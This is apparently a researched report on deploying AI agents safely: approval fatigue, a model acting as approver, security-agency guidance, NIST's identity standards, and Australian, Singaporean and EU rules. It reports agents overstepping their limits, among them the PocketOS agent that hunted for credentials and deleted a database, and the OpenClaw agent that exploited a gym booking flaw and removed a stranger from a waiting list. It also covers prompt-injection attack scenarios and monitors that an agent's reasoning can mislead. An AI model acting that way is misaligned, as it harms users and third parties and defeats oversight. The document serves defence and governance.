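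The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic was also making the case for an automatic alternative. But the decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The decline also fits older research, recounted in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people notice security warnings less each time they see them. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one to make them stop.

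Some users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval entirely or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval off. About half had written their own rules to let some commands through, and these rules were often so broad that they allowed almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

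Developers can't count on catching these mistakes when they review the finished code. A deleted database, for example, leaves no trace in it.

### A model as the approver

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most approval decisions to a second model. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval. The second model checks other actions, such as shell commands, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decisions, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain a prompt injection. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

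Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. An earlier version of auto mode did worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

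Auto mode should block actions such as searching for other credentials after a login error, which is close to what the agent did at PocketOS. A second model will probably detect such an attempt but could miss it, so a narrowly scoped token is still needed. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which actions to ask about

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, asking for approval only of irreversible calls would mean 8 requests in a run of 1,000 calls. If people's attention declined as it did in the tester study, a reviewer who saw all 1,000 calls would catch about one dangerous command in twenty, because 95% of the requests would come after the fiftieth. A reviewer who saw only eight would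 catch about one in six, which is better but still poor, so asking less often isn't enough.

Approval requests also have to be easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. A plan gives people more to judge, and Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people had read the plans. Plan approval works only if the agent keeps to the plan. CaMeL's design would suit plan approval well because its interpreter runs the program as written.

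Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting an agent helps when it is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but would not have saved PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted.

People can also set their own rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that a model had flagged. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

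| | Approved every action | Model flagged some actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection, although the difference from the second group could be due to chance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Part of the gap may be because the strictest people chose "never" and so received fewer requests, leaving the more permissive people to answer them. This can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that "never" had already blocked, this group approved 54% of all unrequested actions when asked, compared with 40% in the group that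 approved everything by hand. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control.

The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. A company can therefore make the firm choices that individuals tend to put off. The online shop could let its agent look up the customer's orders freely and refund up to $100 under the corrected rule, but forbid it to change bank details. Staff would then see only the larger refunds, each with the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims beside the approval button.

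## Security agencies' prerequisites for deploying agents

The online shop had to decide for itself which actions to leave to its agent, but companies now have official advice on such decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies published it on 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion.

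The advice isn't binding. Its main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. But much of the document explains how to secure agents that do riskier work, such as approving payments.

### Five kinds of risk

Privilege risks come from access that an agent doesn't need. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Anyone who steals or misuses the agent's credentials gets the same excess access.

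Design and configuration risks come from how developers set up an agent. In one scenario, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets checks permissions only when it starts, so it goes on to use sensitive account functions after an attacker takes over a scheduling component. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or when someone manipulates it. An agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. In another scenario, an employee asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them. The employee wasn't authorized to delete the logs, but the agent could write to any file.

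Structural risks come from connecting agents to tools and to one another. If one agent invents a fact, the next may act on it. The agencies also warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the author of a malicious tool can make a model more likely to choose it by describing it persuasively.

Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish what went wrong. For example, if one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third sends it, each may have its own log, and staff may be unable to tell which agent made a mistake.

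These categories overlap a lot. The agencies treat the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but the remedy is to remove the agent's permission to write to logs. The PocketOS deletion would fit at least three categories, since the token was too powerful, staging could affect production, and the agent guessed. The list works better as a set of questions to ask about a planned agent than as a way to diagnose a failure.

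### The procurement agent, step by step

The agencies' most detailed scenario about privilege involves an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under a trusted agent's identity, so staff are slow to notice.

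The document doesn't match its controls to these steps, but most of them have an obvious counterpart elsewhere in its advice.

| Step | Control that would interrupt it |
|---|---|
| The agent gets broad access | Separate agents for purchasing, email and contracts, each with the minimum access |
| Nobody reviews the access after launch | Expiring permissions and regular audits |
| Other agents trust its decisions | Checking important outputs against another source |
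| An attacker takes over a minor tool | An approved list of tools and versions, verified regularly |
| The attacker gains the agent's full authority | Credentials limited to each sub-task |
| The agent acts on the attacker's requests | Checking what the requester may do |
| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval of high-impact actions |
| The logs look legitimate | Independent monitoring that flags unusual behaviour |

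Some of these controls are weaker than they look. An approved list doesn't help if the attacker takes over a tool already on it, as happened to customers who had approved Drift. The agencies also recommend authenticating every message between agents, but that doesn't help here because the messages really do come from the procurement agent. If the agent writes the summary that a human approver reads, the attacker may influence it, so the approver should see the bank details and contract as recorded in the finance system.

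Splitting access among separate tools is the most dependable control because it works even if nobody notices the attack. A tool that only looks up suppliers' prices could not send a payment, even if an attacker controlled it.

### What to settle before launch

The agencies advise organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. An ordinary script could produce a monthly report that requires the same steps each time, and sometimes the best solution is to stop producing the report.

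If an agent is worthwhile, the next step is threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the system, how they would do it and what would stop them. At the online shop, a dishonest customer might want a refund they aren't owed, and a thief might want other customers' addresses. The refund cap limits what the customer can take but doesn't protect the addresses, so the shop needs a separate control for those.

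Each agent should have its own identity, with unique cryptographic keys, and an entry in a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. This rule makes the register much more useful than the interface records that companies neglect. The agencies also recommend comparing the register with the agents that are running. However, an agent that logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee, so the register won't catch it.

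Appendix A of the document lists security measures that organisations should have in place before introducing agents. Organisations should limit access to the exact resources, operations and period the work requires, replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and withdraw any extra rights as soon as a sub-task is finished. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains. If the token had expired after that job, it would have been useless by the time the coding agent found it.

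In Appendix A, the agencies tell organisations to use only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts". This prerequisite is harder to meet, because the agencies also write that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every agent. It is more reasonable to expect the owner to know what a component can access and what actions it can trigger.

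The organisation should also restrict the agent to an approved list of tools, each described plainly in a standard format, and decide who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. It needs a tested plan for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack on the agent. The shop could rehearse this by revoking the refund agent's credential, timing how long that takes and confirming that the next refund fails. The limits in the earlier example allow 20 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, so revoking the credential an hour sooner reduces the largest possible loss by $2,000.

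### How much evidence justifies more access

An agent should launch with limited access and close supervision, then gain more access and independence as the operator learns how it behaves. The agencies recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce an agent's access. They don't suggest how much evidence is enough, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea.

Suppose the shop's agent starts by drafting refunds, which staff check before issuing them. If it got 1% of refunds wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So after 300 correct drafts in a row, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The shop needs about 3,000 in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

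At 50 refunds a day, 300 drafts take six days and 3,000 take two months. A six-day trial might be enough to let the agent issue refunds of up to $100, since an error rate of 1% would cost at most $50 a day on average. Raising the limit to $1,500 should probably wait for the two-month trial. At an error rate of 0.1%, the average loss would be no more than $75 a day.

These averages apply only if future requests resemble those in the trial. A good record with honest customers is little evidence of how the agent would respond to a prompt injection, so the shop has to test that separately with simulated attacks, which the agencies recommend running in a sandbox before launch. The shop should also restart the count when it changes the model or adds a tool. The 300 correct drafts are very weak evidence of the agent's reliability if the staff who checked them had approval fatigue.

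The shop should decide in advance when to reduce the agent's access. For example, it might return the agent to drafting after two wrong refunds in a week. Otherwise, staff who have come to rely on the agent will be tempted to excuse each mistake.

### Checks that continue after launch

The agencies want a central service to check every request against current policy. This would have interrupted the attack on the support agent. If staff discover on Wednesday that the scheduling component is compromised and withdraw its permission, an agent that relies on Monday's check will keep using the component, whereas a new check will block the component's next request.

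If a central service breaks down, its owner has to choose between stopping every agent and letting them run unchecked. The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and consult a person when uncertain, and stopping seems right here too. The shop can manage for an hour without automatic refunds. If an agent does more urgent work, its owner needs a way to continue that work without the agent.

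An agent should receive credentials for particularly powerful actions only when it needs them. It should not be able to change its own permissions, and any authority it passes to another agent should have an expiry date and a recorded chain of approvals.

The agencies also recommend monitoring agents' tool calls, results and internal reasoning, and keeping the logs where agents can't alter them. They advise using several independent monitors, which is sensible because an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its models' break-ins. If a monitor detects unexpected behaviour, software should automatically restrict the agent's permissions. In the procurement scenario, an automatic block on payments to new bank accounts could limit the damage while someone investigates.

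The document lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them. A large bank could assign a team to them, but a small company would have to work out which ones matter most.

### An agent books a gym class

In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, to book his morning workouts. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the assistant found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The assistant tested a flaw on the person in first place, removing them from the list.

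Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded on 11 August that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. ASD cited the incident as an example of an agent achieving its goal through a loophole, and repeated its advice to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

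But most people would consider booking a gym class a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The harm came from what the agent could access, which Andrew had no reason to know. Requiring his approval before any action that affected another customer would have helped if the agent had recognised such an action and described it clearly.

The gym's software supplier could have prevented the removal more reliably by checking that each reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. The shop's refund rule makes the same check. Checking ownership would also have stopped a dishonest customer, and it doesn't depend on recognising that the request came from an agent. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, writes that many small businesses share the gym's weakness.

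### NIST's project on agent identity

The six agencies recommend strong identities for agents but leave the technical details to others. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems, hopes to supply some of those details. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed using commercial products in the centre's laboratories to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents.

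The paper asks for advice on basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last longer than one task, and how an agent could convey what it intends to do. It covers agents inside a company that can control both the agents and the systems they use. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so the paper would be of little help to the gym.

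NIST's post *Back to the Future*, published in August, argues that early agent deployments are repeating old mistakes. People share their passwords with agents, give them permanent keys and broad access, run them under their own accounts, and rely too heavily on approval requests. The post also warns that an agent can ask its user for a password through a request for more information. Under MCP's rules, developers should not use these requests for sensitive information.

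### One refund with three identity standards

Several of the standards NIST recommends do different jobs, which are easiest to follow through a single refund.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives a running program a cryptographic identity. When the shop's refund agent starts, it requests an identity from SPIRE, software that implements the framework. SPIRE checks facts about the program, such as the machine it runs on and the system account it runs under, and issues a short-lived certificate that names it as the refund agent, so the shop doesn't have to store a permanent password in a file where another agent could find it. The certificate identifies the program but doesn't give it permission to do anything.

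The program around the model next requests a token from the payment provider's authorisation server. Using Rich Authorization Requests, it can limit its request to this one refund:

```
type:      refund
order:     4417
maximum:   60 USD
```

If the server approves, the token permits only that refund. The standard provides a common way to send these details, but the payment provider still has to define what a refund request contains and enforce it at the endpoint.

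A proof-of-possession token protects this permission from theft because it works only with the program's private key. For each request, the program signs a short statement that includes the endpoint's address and the time, and the payment provider checks the signature. If Railway's tokens had worked this way, the one in PocketOS's files would have been useless by itself, although the agent might have found the private key in the same place.

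Transaction Tokens, another standard still in development, would carry details of the original request from one program to the next, so each agent's authority could narrow as it delegates work. In the procurement scenario, an agent asked to compare prices could then let another agent read a catalogue without letting it pay. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management helps companies create, update and remove accounts across several services, which would make it easier to retire an agent completely.

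### What NIST has finished

| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper on agent identity | Draft published in February, comment period over |
| Summary of comments | Published |
| Posts on agent identity | Two published |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since 15 September |
| Demonstration with commercial products | Planned |
| Practice guide | Planned |
| Work on outside agents from untrusted sources | Possible in a later phase |

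The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference session. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers the summary of comments and still accepts feedback. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses in place of AI.

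In October, NIST followed its August post with Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Its most complete contribution so far is its more general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which it finalised with CISA in September (NIST, 2026). They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including API tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A company can apply that advice to its agents without waiting for the practice guide.

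### Whether agents need a new form of authority

NIST expects secure agent protocols to build on the identity standards that companies already use, though it accepts that those standards will have to evolve. Beaudet and Rufrano, writing for The Digital Chamber, a US blockchain trade association, agree and recommend extending mature standards such as OAuth rather than creating a parallel framework for AI. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, similarly considers agentic AI an evolution of AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

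Aegis Labs (2026), a little-known group, told NIST that existing systems were built for people and conventional service accounts and don't fit agents well. The group wants to treat agents as a third class of actor with their own model of authorisation. In a comment on NIST's August post, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argues that a system should establish an agent's authority for each consequential action, and refuse the action if it can't, even when the agent has a valid identity and access.

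Other critics focus on agents that work across several organisations. Hushmesh, a security company, points out in another comment on the post that trusting an agent also means trusting its operator's infrastructure, staff and key management. It proposes a new system of cryptographic identifiers to make those dependencies verifiable. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, wants each agent to carry its permissions as signed documents that different systems can check. Many of these proposals would create demand for their proponents' products.

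Most respondents seem to fall between the two positions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews a separate NIST consultation on agent security and finds a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement in the same consultation that established security principles are still relevant but need adapting.

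The incidents support NIST's view of the immediate priorities. Companies could have prevented much of the harm at PocketOS and in the Drift theft with narrower permissions, separate environments and limits on where a token worked, none of which required a new theory of authority.

The critics have a better case when every permission is valid. The bookkeeper's assistant was asked to remove duplicate invoices and had permission to delete them, but it also deleted 39 genuine ones. Identifying the assistant more precisely wouldn't have helped. Checking the action against the purpose of the task might have, if the system could tell which invoices were duplicates.

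The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether someone can express a task's purpose precisely enough for software to enforce it. Existing standards can already express "refund up to $60 on order 4417" this precisely. But a person or a model has to interpret "sort out the billing problems" first, and any mistake in that interpretation would carry over into the new system of authority. Progent's experiments show that software can limit how far a model loosens such rules, but someone still has to approve the exceptions.

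Standards groups are working on both approaches. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, compares a proposal by Dick Hardt, which the OpenID Foundation is now considering, with an OAuth extension by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White. Both are called AAuth, although they were developed independently. Flanagan treats an agent's purpose, its identity, the evidence about its circumstances and the policy decision as separate functions. This distinction is useful to buyers because a product that handles identity well may not check purpose at all.

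### Whether "low-risk tasks only" is workable

The agencies argue for confining agents to low-risk tasks because security practices, testing methods and standards are still immature. Until these improve, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that follows this advice loses some productivity, which it can usually recover later, but it reduces the risk of harm that may be permanent, such as a leaked customer database.

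NIST's plans are harder to reconcile with the advice, signed by CISA and the National Security Agency, to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. Two of the three uses that Booth and colleagues suggest for the demonstration are agents that take security actions and agents that help to develop and deploy software. The concept paper describes the security data as sensitive. The two positions are compatible if NIST is preparing for a time when the controls are better, but companies are already using coding agents on live systems.

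The introduction to the agencies' guidance recommends using agents "only" for low-risk tasks, while the conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks and expanding gradually. The conclusion is more practical, and it fits the agencies' detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents never took any.

A strict limit could also lead employees to use agents that their employer can't monitor or shut off. If the employer forbids a useful agent and offers no alternative, some employees will probably connect their own. NIST observes that giving agents personal and company passwords has quickly become common. Atsign, which develops identity software for agents, argues in a comment on NIST's post that people adopt bad practices because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this unless the safe method is also the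 easiest. Atsign has a product to promote, but NIST makes much the same point about consumers.

The rule's bigger weakness is that it classifies tasks rather than actions. Booking a gym class and fixing a problem in staging both looked low-risk. An agent that can only read confidential contracts, in an environment with no outside connection, is doing sensitive work but may be much safer than an agent doing either of those tasks. Elsewhere the agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether someone can reverse them, which is a better basis for deciding what to let it do.

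Small firms will struggle to apply even that test on their own. ASD's statement on the gym asks software developers for security practices "appropriate to their size and risk profile", but a business with five employees is unlikely to run its own policy service or issue cryptographic identities. It can give an agent a separate read-only login, keep a backup the agent can't reach and name someone to switch the agent off. It depends on its suppliers for most of the other controls, much as Railway's customers depended on Railway to delay deletions through its API.

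## Government rules in Australia, Singapore and the European Union

Companies don't have to follow the six agencies' advice. Australia has a technical standard for agents in its own government departments, and Singapore has a voluntary framework for any organisation. The European Union's AI Act is a law that applies to agents as it does to other AI systems. Only the EU's rules carry fines, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

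| | Australia | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Most federal departments | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Developers and users of AI systems, with most duties for high-risk uses |
| What they decide before launch | An accountable person, an impact assessment and any changes it calls for | Suitable tasks, limits, permissions and approval points | For high-risk uses, how to manage risks, keep logs and oversee the system |
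| Does it name tools and permissions? | Yes, partly as recommendations | Yes, in detail | No |
| Who checks | Mostly the department | The organisation, or a tester it hires | Mostly the developer, under a regulator's supervision |
| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### An agent in an Australian department

The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on technology, published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum sets out what federal departments "must" and "should" do with agents, from design to retirement.

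Suppose a department wants an agent to check grant applications and write to applicants about missing documents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says the department must make a person accountable for the agent's decisions, including those it reaches alone over several steps. People must also oversee the agent, either by approving its actions or by watching it and stepping in.

The Digital Transformation Agency requires a department, during design, to give the agent its own identity and limit it to the information and tools it needs. It also recommends that the department list every tool and API the agent will use, specify how the agent may use each one, and keep approvals in place for high-impact tools. Requiring the limit but only recommending the list is odd, because a department can't limit an agent to the tools it needs without working out which ones those are.

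The addendum's clearest stopping point concerns data. The Digital Transformation Agency says a department must not go beyond early design or experiments until it has confirmed that the data's quality, governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy. For the grants agent, that could mean checking who may see applicants' bank statements. The addendum has no equally firm stopping point for credentials, so a department could pass the data check even if the agent's token allows it to delete all the data.

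The design must also include ways to recover from failures. The addendum's list includes automatic rollbacks and minimum technical requirements for a kill switch, which stops the agent in an emergency. The department should make sure the switch also revokes the agent's credentials.

The department must monitor the agent once it is running. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, and recommends close monitoring to make sure it doesn't. An agent whose credential can't delete anything would need much less monitoring.

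When the department retires the agent, it must shut down the agent's processes, delete its memory, and remove or reuse its tools, logs and other resources. The Digital Transformation Agency says this rule is partly meant to prevent lingering access, but credentials aren't on the list of things to remove. A department that removed the logs too soon would also lose its record of what the agent had done.

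### What "must" means in Australia

To meet the technical standard that the addendum extends, departments must satisfy every "required" criterion. The Digital Transformation Agency says the explanatory notes below each criterion are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. Many of the addendum's most useful details, including the kill switch, are in lists below the criteria. Some of these lists begin with "This includes" and others with "This may include", so it is unclear whether a department without a kill switch would meet the standard.

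It is also unclear whether departments have to meet the standard. When the original came out in July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) "encouraged" them to begin applying it. The addendum calls itself best-practice guidance but also says that departments working with agents are "expected to apply" it. The best reading is that "must" refers to what a department has to do to meet the standard, and that the government expects departments to meet it but hasn't clearly ordered them to.

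The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) is the binding document for departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Australian federal government. Its second version took effect on 15 December 2025. It exempts the intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which led the six agencies' guidance on agents.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a department must decide during design whether a new use of AI falls within the policy. If it does, the department must complete an impact assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. It must also add the use to an internal register and reassess it after any material change. If the assessment rates the use high-risk, a board or senior executive must govern it, and the department must report it to the agency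 and review it at least once a year.

The grants agent would fall under the policy because it uses personal data and can influence official decisions. But none of these binding requirements mentions tools or credentials. A department could therefore complete the assessment and name an owner, yet still give the agent an administrator's key unless the assessor asked about it.

The Digital Transformation Agency says the policy also exempts early experiments that don't commit the department to anything, can't harm anyone and add no privacy or security risks. A department could conclude in good faith that it was exempt if it wrongly believed, as Anthropic did, that its test environment was sealed.

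These duties are only now taking effect. Departments have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones.

There is little to force them to comply. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) note in *AI Transparency in Practice* that the policy sets no consequences for a breach and that courts are unlikely to enforce it. They know of no other mandatory document specifically about AI in the federal government.

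Weatherall and colleagues also checked how well departments followed the policy's first version, which required most of them to publish a statement about their use of AI by February 2025. Six months later, they found 110 statements, but none for 30 bodies that the policy may have covered. Eleven statements did not say that the body had appointed an accountable official, although the policy required one, and 14 did not address human oversight. Failures involving internal registers or agents' permissions would be harder to find, because outsiders can't normally see them.

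### How Singapore limits agents in advance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates communications and media and promotes the country's digital industries. It developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

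IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). An agent that may read any file without asking but can't change any has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. A company can restrict either one. For example, if it needs the agent to work unsupervised at night, it can remove the tools that make permanent changes.

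The framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to assess the risk before they choose a task for an agent. The risk is higher if the agent can access sensitive data, contact outside systems, write data as well as read it, or take actions that are hard to reverse. The framework then asks organisations to give the agent only the tools and data the task requires, write a fixed procedure for routine work, and plan how to take the agent offline. IMDA prefers blocking the agent's access to a tool over prompting the agent not to use it.

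Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central system should issue and track these identities. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. This rule stops a junior employee's agent from opening the board's files, but it does little when the person is an administrator. PocketOS's token, for example, gave the agent no more access than the account's owner had.

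A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, shows how specific a permission can be. Before each month's payroll, the human resources director issues a credential for that payroll only. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, sets limits on expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. If base salaries total $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can't send more than $525,000. Isolated hardware enforces the limits and holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent works with reference codes and never receives the account numbers.

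Dayos, which makes business software, sorted its internal IT requests into three groups before launching an agent to handle them. It considered how much damage a mistake could do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve them without an engineer |
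| 30% | Failed API connections, accounting changes | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The sorting is sensible, though it is hard to judge whether an action is reversible. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because staff can undo them, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's decisions biweekly. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to customer records, withdrawing that access won't retrieve what the person has already copied. Dayos could reduce this risk by letting the agent grant access only to systems without sensitive data.

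IMDA also wants people to approve irreversible and high-stakes actions, and organisations to check that those people are paying attention. It suggests measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject a request. Tencent's CodeBuddy, the coding assistant IMDA uses as an example, is weaker on human approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy does ask again when a previously approved kind of command looks suspicious.

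### What voluntary status means in practice

Singapore's framework "provides guidance to organisations", according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. Companies don't need to register their agents or get approval, and the framework sets no penalty for giving an agent unlimited access.

Organisations can also follow the framework in very different ways. One of its case studies is Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that designed its 26 internal agents to have "access to as much information as possible". That is hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice on least privilege. Stability was much stricter with its first agent for outsiders, which uses a separate set of data and receives messages only after an employee has vetted them. But the internal agents can take actions, and if they also read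 emails or web pages written by outsiders, they too could be manipulated through prompt injection.

Voluntary advice also tends to reach the organisations already looking for it. In May 2026 IMDA published recommendations for using OpenClaw safely, including separate credentials and approvals enforced by software. Three months later Andrew's OpenClaw assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. IMDA had written the recommendations for organisations, so an individual user like Andrew was unlikely to read them.

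A customer can make parts of the framework binding by putting them in a contract. IMDA advises organisations to ask their suppliers for API keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. A large bank can probably insist on these terms, but a small shop usually can't.

Singapore is also making compliance easier to test. On 14 October, the government released a starter kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). It announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms the same day, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation would help companies choose a competent tester, but they could still launch an agent without hiring one.

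Singapore's government may go further. In October it said that existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. On 4 November a minister told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

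### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies an AI system mainly by its intended purpose, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is the deployer.

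Several duties for high-risk systems could affect an agent's access to tools.

| Duty | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider looks for foreseeable risks and misuse, and reduces them by design, for example by removing a tool |
| Logs (Article 12) | The system records events automatically, which could include its tool calls |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A person can understand, override and stop the agent |
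| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | The agent resists outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example through prompt injection |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | The user follows the instructions, assigns a trained overseer, monitors the agent, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these articles mentions API keys, tokens or scopes, so the provider has to work out which permissions they imply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Australia recommends a similar list, covering tools and APIs, but does not require it.

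The paper also concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers earlier candidates might gradually change how it ranks new ones. If that is right, the provider would have to limit such an agent's memory or keep it off the market, because better credentials wouldn't make it lawful.

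### The EU's new dates and draft guidance

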